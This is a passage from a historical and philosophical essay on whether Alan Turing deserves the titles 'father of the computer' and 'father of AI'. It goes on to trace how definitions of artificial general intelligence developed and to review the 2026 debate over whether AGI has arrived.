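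In 2012, more than a hundred academic meetings and an opera in Finland marked the centenary of Turing's birth. The chairman of a House of Commons committee said Turing had affected every discipline in science. Bullynck and colleagues think the celebrations encouraged people to see him as the inventor of both the modern computer and artificial intelligence.

The 2014 film *The Imitation Game* shows Turing building the bombe by himself with a screwdriver. He worked out its logical design, but engineers under Harold Keen at the British Tabulating Machine Company developed it, and another codebreaker, Gordon Welchman, contributed an important improvement. The film ends with the claim that Turing's machine led to research on "Turing Machines", which we now call computers. CASTAC's *How influential was Alan Turing?* (2015), an essay on an anthropology blog, calls this line "almost ludicrous".

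Popular writers now often use the title "father of AI", but they disagree on who holds it. TechRadar's *The $13,500 that changed the fate of humanity* (2026) gives it to Turing in a caption, although the article is about the Dartmouth proposal. BCS, the British professional body for computing, calls him "the father of modern AI" on a page that wrongly places the Turing test in his 1936 paper instead of his 1950 one. Business Today's *Who is the father of artificial intelligence?* (2026) names John McCarthy, partly because he coined the term "artificial intelligence". The telecom company Deutsche Telekom has introduced Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher born nine years after Turing died, as "often described as the father of AI".

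### The quarrel over the computer

Historians have argued much more about whether Turing invented the computer than about whether he founded AI. In January 2013 Moshe Vardi, the editor of the ACM's magazine, called the claim that Turing had invented the stored program "simply ahistorical". Copeland replied in *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (HuffPost, 2013). He accepted that von Neumann, in his 1945 report on the EDVAC, was the first to explain how to turn Turing's ideas into electronics, but insisted that the "fundamental conception" was Turing's.

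Copeland and Proudfoot support this claim by tracing who knew whom. Turing and von Neumann got to know each other at Princeton between 1936 and 1938. During the war Max Newman showed Turing's 1936 paper to Thomas Flowers, the engineer who was building Colossus, though Flowers did not follow up the idea. In February 1946 Newman wrote to von Neumann about his plans for a computing section at Manchester and said he was "in close touch with Turing".

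Haigh answered Copeland in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014). The papers left by the computer builders of the 1940s rarely mention Turing's theory. Their designs followed the EDVAC report, which Turing had read before he designed the ACE. The report described numbered memory locations, and instructions made up of an operation and the addresses it applies to. Turing's 1936 paper has neither, and it doesn't describe a machine that alters its own instructions. Von Neumann allowed a program to alter only part of an instruction. In "add the number in position 6809", for example, an EDVAC program could change the 6809 but not the "add".

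Haigh concludes that the EDVAC report would have been the same without Turing's paper, except perhaps for its circuit notation. Von Neumann had borrowed that notation from McCulloch and Pitts, who had cited Turing.

Haigh also objects to Copeland's use of late recollections. Copeland believes that Turing wanted to build a universal machine from the start, but he bases this on what one of Turing's former lecturers remembered after real computers existed. Haigh compares Copeland's work to a good legal brief, which is full of detailed evidence but omits interpretations that would hurt the client.

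A typescript of lectures that von Neumann wrote in 1945 has since turned up among the papers of his colleague Herman Goldstine. In it he explains the universal machine clearly and correctly, so Copeland was right that he understood it by then. But von Neumann used it only to make a point about what machines can calculate in principle, then moved on to circuits without basing any feature of his design on it. He also probably wrote the lectures shortly after the EDVAC report. Haigh's main argument therefore still holds.

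Edgar Daylight, a historian of programming, extends the argument to other builders. As he points out in *Turing's Influence on Programming* (2012), Konrad Zuse in Germany had a general-purpose machine working in 1941 and Howard Aiken at Harvard had one in 1944, and neither of them relied on Turing. Daylight also thinks that someone would have discovered the universal machine without Turing, largely thanks to the logician Emil Post. (In notes to his article *A Turing Tale*, Daylight admits that Post's own model did not include one.)

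Daylight argues that Turing mattered more to programmers after his death than to engineers during his life. At a conference in Washington in 1954, most speakers described programs that translated mathematical notation into instructions for one particular computer, but Saul Gorn and John Carr wanted a language that would work on any computer. Turing's universal machine gave them a theoretical reason to think this was possible. It also showed that one designer can provide as a program what another builds into the hardware. Gorn and Carr were close colleagues of Perlis, the first winner of the Turing Award.

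Many others in computing knew nothing of this. A 1953 definition of "Türing Machine" attributed the umlaut to people's assumption that "anything so incomprehensible must be Teutonic". Charles Bachman, who won the Turing Award in 1973, said that until then he "did not really know who Alan Turing was". Daylight's *Turing — the Father of Computer Science* therefore treats the phrase in its title as a later construction, made possible when a small group in the ACM took up textbook versions of the 1936 paper in the 1950s.

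### Why a discipline wants a hero

Bullynck and colleagues compare Turing with the German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Early in the nineteenth century, the Prussian minister Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted mathematics to be a university subject in its own right. To represent it he chose Gauss, the only German praised in a report to Napoleon on the progress of mathematics. At the end of the century Felix Klein, who was building up the mathematics department at Göttingen, presented Gauss as a man whose practical work grew out of his theory, which suited Klein's plans for an alliance between pure mathematics and industry. French mathematicians later admired Gauss for his abstraction, and after the computer arrived others rediscovered him as a great calculator.

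Computer science needed a hero for similar reasons. Haigh writes in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* that the new discipline needed a body of theory that did not belong to engineers or applied mathematicians to win respect in universities. Its builders took Turing's paper from mathematical logic and made it the foundation of a field that already existed. Theorists also did much to organise the centenary, and many of them believed that Turing must have invented the computer because he had written the theory.

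This explains why Turing became famous when he did, but it cannot show whether he deserved to be. Humboldt and Klein used Gauss's reputation for their own purposes, yet Gauss was still one of the greatest mathematicians. Judging a claim about Turing still requires looking at what he wrote and who used it.

### Which arguments apply to AI

Hodges makes the boldest claim for Turing as the founder of AI. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes that Turing's argument that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain "founded" the AI programme of the following decades. He also rejects the common view that people thought of AI only in the 1950s, after computers had succeeded at arithmetic, arguing that Turing was interested in mechanising the mind from the outset. The dates support him, since Turing told Ashby in 1946 about modelling the brain, before any stored-program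 computer had run.

But Hodges says in the same entry that Turing "largely lost recognition and influence" by failing to publish and promote work such as the 1948 report. Turing could still have founded the programme only if founding it means stating its central claim early, whether or not he influenced the people who later carried it out.

Copeland and Proudfoot base their case on what Turing did first. They credit him with the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence, in 1947, and the first manifesto of AI, in 1948, and say he anticipated connectionism. They also call him a pioneer of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, because from 1951 he used the Manchester machine to study biological growth. Hodges thinks this description is misleading because researchers in artificial life explore the logic of evolution without worrying about particular bodies,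 whereas Turing wanted to know which chemical processes could produce the forms of real organisms. In their timeline, Copeland and Proudfoot credit Oettinger with the first program capable of learning, so Turing's firsts in AI are mostly ideas and proposals, not working programs.

Haigh's main argument against calling Turing the inventor of the computer is that doing so means reading a paper about the limits of mathematical proof as a design for a machine. That argument does not apply to these firsts, because Turing discussed machine intelligence openly and at length in both the 1947 lecture and the 1950 paper.

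Wartime secrecy is another argument in Turing's favour that applies to the history of the computer but not to that of AI. Copeland and Proudfoot can fairly say that secrecy distorted the computer's history, because for decades von Neumann and others described ENIAC as the first electronic computing machine. Secrecy had little to do with the neglect of Turing's work on machine intelligence. It may explain the neglect of the lost paper from Bletchley Park, but the 1948 report was never a military secret.

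Haigh's warning about late recollections applies fully to the history of AI, both to Michie's memory of the lost paper and to McCarthy's later praise of Turing.

Haigh's point about institutions also applies to Turing, who founded no journal, laboratory or degree course and trained no large group of students. Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* describes how McCarthy and Minsky started the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, McCarthy set up another at Stanford, where he had moved by 1962, and Newell and Simon founded a third at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Those are still the three top-ranked American universities for AI. Other people therefore trained the researchers, though this is no criticism of Turing, who died before anyone had the chance to set up such a laboratory.

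### Being first, being read and being influential

Much of the disagreement about the title comes from treating three different achievements as one. A person can be the first to do something even if nobody reads their work. Ron Eglash, in a comment on the CASTAC essay, gives the example of Gregor Mendel, who is still called the father of genetics even though his discovery of the laws of heredity had no effect on biology until other scientists repeated it decades later.

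The number of people who read Turing is also an imperfect measure of his influence. Shannon and McCarthy, for example, wrote about the imitation game but did not take up the child machine. Carr and Gorn learned about the universal machine largely from a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, so Turing could have influenced them even if they never read him.

The following table applies these tests to Turing's four main texts.

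| Text | What was new | Who could read it before 1956 | Known effect on early AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 paper | the universal machine | mathematicians and logicians | supplied the theory of computation |
| 1947 lecture | a public case for machine intelligence | few beyond those who heard it | none known |
| 1948 report | trainable random networks and a research programme | laboratory staff and friends | little known before it was published in 1968 |
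| 1950 article | the imitation game and the child machine | anyone with access to *Mind* | answers to sceptics, and perhaps McCarthy's definition of the goal |

The 1936 paper, which does not mention machine intelligence, may have had the largest effect of the four. Daylight insists in *Difficulties of Writing About Turing's Legacy* that anyone making a general claim about Turing's influence should first find several specific people for whom it is true. One of his examples is McCarthy, whose work on the programming language Lisp drew on the universal machine. McCarthy described a Lisp function that could carry out any Lisp program, much as the universal machine carries out the table of any other machine. His group then had a working Lisp interpreter, a program that runs other programs directly. Researchers wrote much of the AI of the next few decades in Lisp.

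Whether Turing was first also depends on what one counts. In 1863 Samuel Butler wrote about machines surpassing people, and in 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played a simple chess endgame. Neither discussed programming a general-purpose computer to learn and reason, and Turing made the earliest surviving case for it that historians have found.

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and an active member of the ACM, published the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, a year before the *Mind* article. In *Conjoined Twins*, Haigh explains that Berkeley thought computers were already thinking. Berkeley counted a machine as thinking if it handled information, moved it from one part to another, and flexibly controlled the order of its operations. He gave instructions for building such a machine at home from two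 light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers. He also predicted machine translation, speech recognition and automated psychological therapy.

Berkeley's book came two years after Turing's London lecture, so it does not affect Turing's priority, but it matters when judging influence. Hardly anyone now calls Berkeley the father of AI, yet Herbert Simon, one of its most important founders, came to the subject through him. Simon first learned about computers by reading Berkeley and building a small logic kit sold as a "genuine brain machine".

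Turing therefore earns the title in the same sense as Mendel, the "father of genetics". He made the earliest known sustained argument for machine intelligence, and others later reached several of his ideas independently. In Britain he also had intellectual successors, through Donald Michie. The title is misleading if it suggests that American AI grew out of his proposals.

### Histories written since 2023

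Recent historians have focused less on who deserves the title than on whether AI is the kind of thing that has a father. Haigh remarks that, strictly, the history of AI begins with the term in 1955, and the five-part history that Haigh (2025) announced as complete in *History of artificial intelligence* starts there. He describes early AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. Researchers were already working on automata and neural networks under other names.

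Haigh argues that AI was set apart by the idea that only certain tasks that are hard to program, such as learning, using language or showing creativity, should count as thought. This was a retreat from Berkeley's claim that every computer thinks. Haigh counts Turing's 1950 paper as part of that retreat, since Turing asked for a machine that could converse convincingly and expected this to take fifty years. Turing therefore has a better claim to the title than the field's naming in 1955 suggests, because he had already set this higher standard.

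*An introduction to the history of AI* (2023), which opens a special issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*, describes both the story that AI began at Dartmouth in 1956 and the story that Turing invented it in 1950 as "origin myths". The contributors instead trace AI to older methods of managing workers, classifying populations and governing colonies, some of which go back to the sixteenth century. Truitt, introducing another group of essays, finds that people also used earlier automata to test the limits of what is human.

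These histories answer a different question from the one about Turing. A historian can show that a government's face-recognition system owes more to nineteenth-century methods of classifying people than to the imitation game without disputing that Turing proposed machine intelligence in 1947. But the introduction also observes that researchers have used the name "AI" for programs that manipulate symbols, databases of expert rules and systems that find patterns in large amounts of data, which on the surface have very little in common. If these are three subjects under one name, no single person is likely to be the father of all of them.

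McCarthy, the other favourite for the title, faces the same difficulty. He named the field, and he and his colleagues built its first American laboratories around the manipulation of symbols. Haigh recounts that they defined the field to exclude much of the work on neural networks that it had inherited from cybernetics. Yet almost everything people now call AI comes from neural networks.

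## Turing's goal and artificial general intelligence

At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Researchers with a similar aim now usually call this goal artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term appeared almost fifty years after Turing's paper, and the people who use it disagree about what a machine must do to qualify.

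### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that new technologies could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. By AGI, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle. One of his reasons for expecting them to overtake people was that anyone could copy such a machine "without a 20-year educational process", which resembles Turing's reasoning.

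The term spread through a book whose editors had not heard of Gubrud. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on machines with broad abilities at and beyond the human level. He thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel preferred it to "strong AI", partly because John Searle had already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines really have minds.

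*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001. It quotes the book's definition, which requires some self-understanding and self-control, success with varied problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. It also quotes Gubrud's definition but omits the words "industrial or military", which makes that definition look more like the later ones.

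In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an exact measure. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored an agent by adding up its results in all of them:

score = sum of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a universal machine. An environment with a three-digit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a ten-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent needs to do well in many environments to get a high score.

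The measure depends on Turing's universal machine, and its main problem is that there are many possible universal machines, so a program that is short on one may be long on another. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of definitions, points out that the right choice of universal machine can make any software agent rank as the most intelligent. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case.

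### From a charter to a percentage

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition mattered commercially because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once depended on whether AGI had arrived. The programmer Simon Willison observed that such a contract requires both companies to know when that has happened. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

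According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris in 2023 reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies of AGI, including Turing's, and decided to judge systems by what they can do, not by how they do it. They then divided AGI into levels, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" AGI performs as well as the median skilled adult at most tasks, an "Expert" matches the top 10 per cent, a "Virtuoso" matches the top 1 per cent, and a "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general, and propose adding five degrees of generality.

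*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts tests that psychologists give people and divides the score equally among ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. A system that lacked only this last ability would score 90 per cent, although it would be like an employee who forgot each day's work overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI only if it scores 100 per cent.

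The newer DeepMind framework also has ten parts, including attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They say that a system above the median in all ten abilities would match at least half the sample. That understates how demanding the standard is, because the system would outperform a different half of the sample on each ability. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. They are related, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half.

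### How Turing's goal compares

| Source | Breadth | Learning | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1948–1951 | all purely intellectual fields | his preferred route to the goal | not part of the goal |
| Gubrud, 1997 | any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence | must acquire general knowledge | central, along with military value |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | varied complex problems | must learn to solve unforeseen problems | not mentioned |
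| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | most economically valuable work | not mentioned | the measure itself |
| DeepMind's levels, 2023 | most non-physical tasks | includes learning new skills | not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | ten mental abilities | storing new memories counts for a tenth | deliberately left out |

Turing's goal is broader than the one in OpenAI's charter in one respect, since he wrote "all" intellectual fields and OpenAI wrote "most" work. But he asked only that machines compete with people, whereas OpenAI requires them to outperform people. His goal also excludes manual work, which the charter does not.

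Turing gave learning more weight than most of these definitions do. The machine he sketched in 1951 relied on a record of its whole past. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, so it fails at something central to his plan, even though it had learned an enormous amount before its release.

None of the later definitions requires a machine to pass for a person. Gubrud said explicitly that the machine need not resemble a human, and DeepMind's researchers ignore how a system gets its results. Hendrycks and colleagues use human tests, but they give full marks for speed to a machine with inhumanly fast reactions, which would reveal that it was a machine in the imitation game. Turing's goal, unlike his test, does not require imitation either, because a machine could compete with mathematicians without being able to imitate one.

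Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sense organs or limbs. Turing likewise thought a machine could go a long way without a body, but he also wanted people to try giving a machine good sense organs. Copeland notes in his introduction to Turing's paper that the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that AI researchers had long "all but ignored" this second approach. One of the robots Brooks built in response wandered around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting empty drink cans.

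### The five fields of 1948

In his 1948 report, Turing asked what a "brain" could do if it had almost no body. He suggested five fields: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He liked games and cryptography best because they needed little contact with the outside world. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, because it is the most human, but that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

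Games were the first of the five fields in which machines beat the best people. Turing had listed chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, and Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The French program NooK beat eight bridge champions in 2022, although only at card play, without the bidding. Each of these programs was built to play a single game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an example of a narrow system at the "Virtuoso" level.

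Turing was wrong about languages, because models learned to converse from text, without a body. By 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 could converse competently in long written exchanges in everyday Finnish. Machines have matched people at using language, but they needed far more words than a child hears to learn it.

The same models also translate, and the annual contest at the WMT conference on machine translation shows how much they have improved. In 2025 its organisers, Tom Kocmi and colleagues, included general language models alongside specialised systems. They looked for difficult texts because ordinary ones were already too easy to show clearly which systems were best.

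Turing thought cryptography would perhaps be the most rewarding field, because a codebreaker's work resembles a physicist's. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of nature, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the day's key to a constant the physicist has to measure. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, The Record (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed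 the discovery as new and valid.

Mathematics has changed the most in the past year. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October with a version that a computer can check. The result implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, improving even slightly on the standard approximate answers is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. According to Aaronson, OpenAI also proved that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory.

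AI can therefore compete with people in all five fields, and in several it surpasses the best people. This falls short of competing in "all purely intellectual fields", since Turing chose these five partly because they were easy to separate from the rest of life. In a game or a proof, success is clearly defined, and a machine can often check its own work. In law, history and management, success is much less clear and much harder for a machine to check. Turing expected language to come later than the other fields, but models trained on language are now responsible for much of the progress in them.

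### Has AGI arrived?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in *Nature*, arguing that it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Nobody can do every such task, and people who make mistakes still count as intelligent. We also judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that machines should not have to meet a stricter standard.

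They arrange the evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation, and the next includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. They thought language models had reached both. The highest tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. The mathematical results of the following autumn strengthen their case because they are at least major discoveries, though in only one subject.

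Chen and colleagues present Turing as an ally. They cite GPT-4.5's success in the imitation game and compare some of their critics to the people Turing accused of hiding their heads in the sand. They group Turing with Copernicus and Darwin as thinkers who lowered humanity's opinion of itself. They also assume, "as we think Turing would have done", that people have general intelligence.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts this last point in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computing machine, but Easwaran sees no sign that he applied it to intelligence, a word that appears only once in the 1950 paper after the title. This is a fair reason not to read "general intelligence" back into that paper. Turing's 1948 report comes closer to the idea because it compares an educated cortex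 to a universal machine, though he thought intelligence also needed initiative.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, rejects the question, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story makes the more specific complaint that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, yet dismiss the objection that language models lack bodies as biased towards human beings. Story thinks controlling one's movements is also a human cognitive ability. Turing's wording avoids this difficulty because his claim covered only purely intellectual fields.

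Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, argues against holding people and machines to the same standard of evidence. He compares judging intelligence to judging fruit in a shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation apples. Similarly, good answers from a person are evidence of intelligence partly because we know that a human brain produced them. Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer matters, but this shows only that language models' answers alone are weaker evidence of intelligence, not that the models are unintelligent. When he calls them an "unintelligent system", he assumes what he needs to prove.

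In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand a reply they published in *Nature*, arguing that high test scores do not prove flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. In one experiment they cite, language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but reached their verdicts differently. When there was little evidence, people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is good evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. It counts against Chen and colleagues only if general intelligence requires the human process, or if the difference makes the models fail at tasks that people can do.

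Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of changing what AGI originally meant. They treat definitions based on economic work as a recent departure, but the earliest known definition, Gubrud's, was about replacing people in industry and war. They also say that AI's solutions to some of the open problems listed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly recombined existing techniques. If Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, that is no longer true of AI's best work.

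OpenAI joined the argument on 3 September 2026 with an announcement covered in Fried's (2026) *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In remarks quoted in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported objections from Australian specialists. Brockman's answer makes the claim hard to test, although OpenAI's charter contains a testable definition.

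People can therefore agree about a model's abilities and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of definitions with the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the human tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was unclear under economic definitions because there was too little evidence about machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date even if the definitions still give different results.

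Forecasts also depend on definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked about AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is closer to Turing's "all purely intellectual fields" than most definitions of AGI, though it sets a higher standard than competing on equal terms. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, in 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn, so its members might now choose earlier dates. Because the definition covers every such occupation, slow progress in just one would delay the date.

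### The case against imitating people

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) blames Turing for setting the wrong goal. In *The Turing Trap*, he argues that researchers since 1950 have focused too much on machines that match human abilities, when machines that extend them could create more wealth that is more widely shared. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, from herding sheep to making pots. They would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most later gains came from doing things that nobody could do before.

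Brynjolfsson also worries that workers will lose power. Machines that help workers make them more valuable, so they can demand a share of what they produce, but workers who are replaced lose this bargaining power and much of their political influence, and come to depend on whoever owns the machines. This is the trap, because people without power cannot change the arrangement. He thinks businesses, engineers and governments all have too much reason to choose replacement, for example where wages are taxed more than capital.

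This is partly fair as a criticism of the imitation game, since teaching a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that it passes for a person makes it less useful. But Turing proposed the game as a way of judging whether machines could think, not as a specification for products, and he did not choose his five fields for their human qualities. He considered learning languages the most human of them but impractical, and he had the highest hopes for cryptography, where a machine that merely matched a person would have been of limited use.

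The worry about replacement applies to Turing more directly. He wrote about machines competing with people rather than assisting them. In 1947 he expected the ACE to replace its own programmers and operators, and he said nothing about their wages. But Gubrud and OpenAI later made replacing workers the measure of success, which Turing did not do, so Brynjolfsson's criticism fits their definitions better than Turing's goal.

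Brynjolfsson himself is one of Hendrycks's 32 co-authors on the definition, which compares machines with people but leaves out economic value. The two positions are compatible, because human abilities can be a useful measure of machines' progress without being a plan for how to use them.
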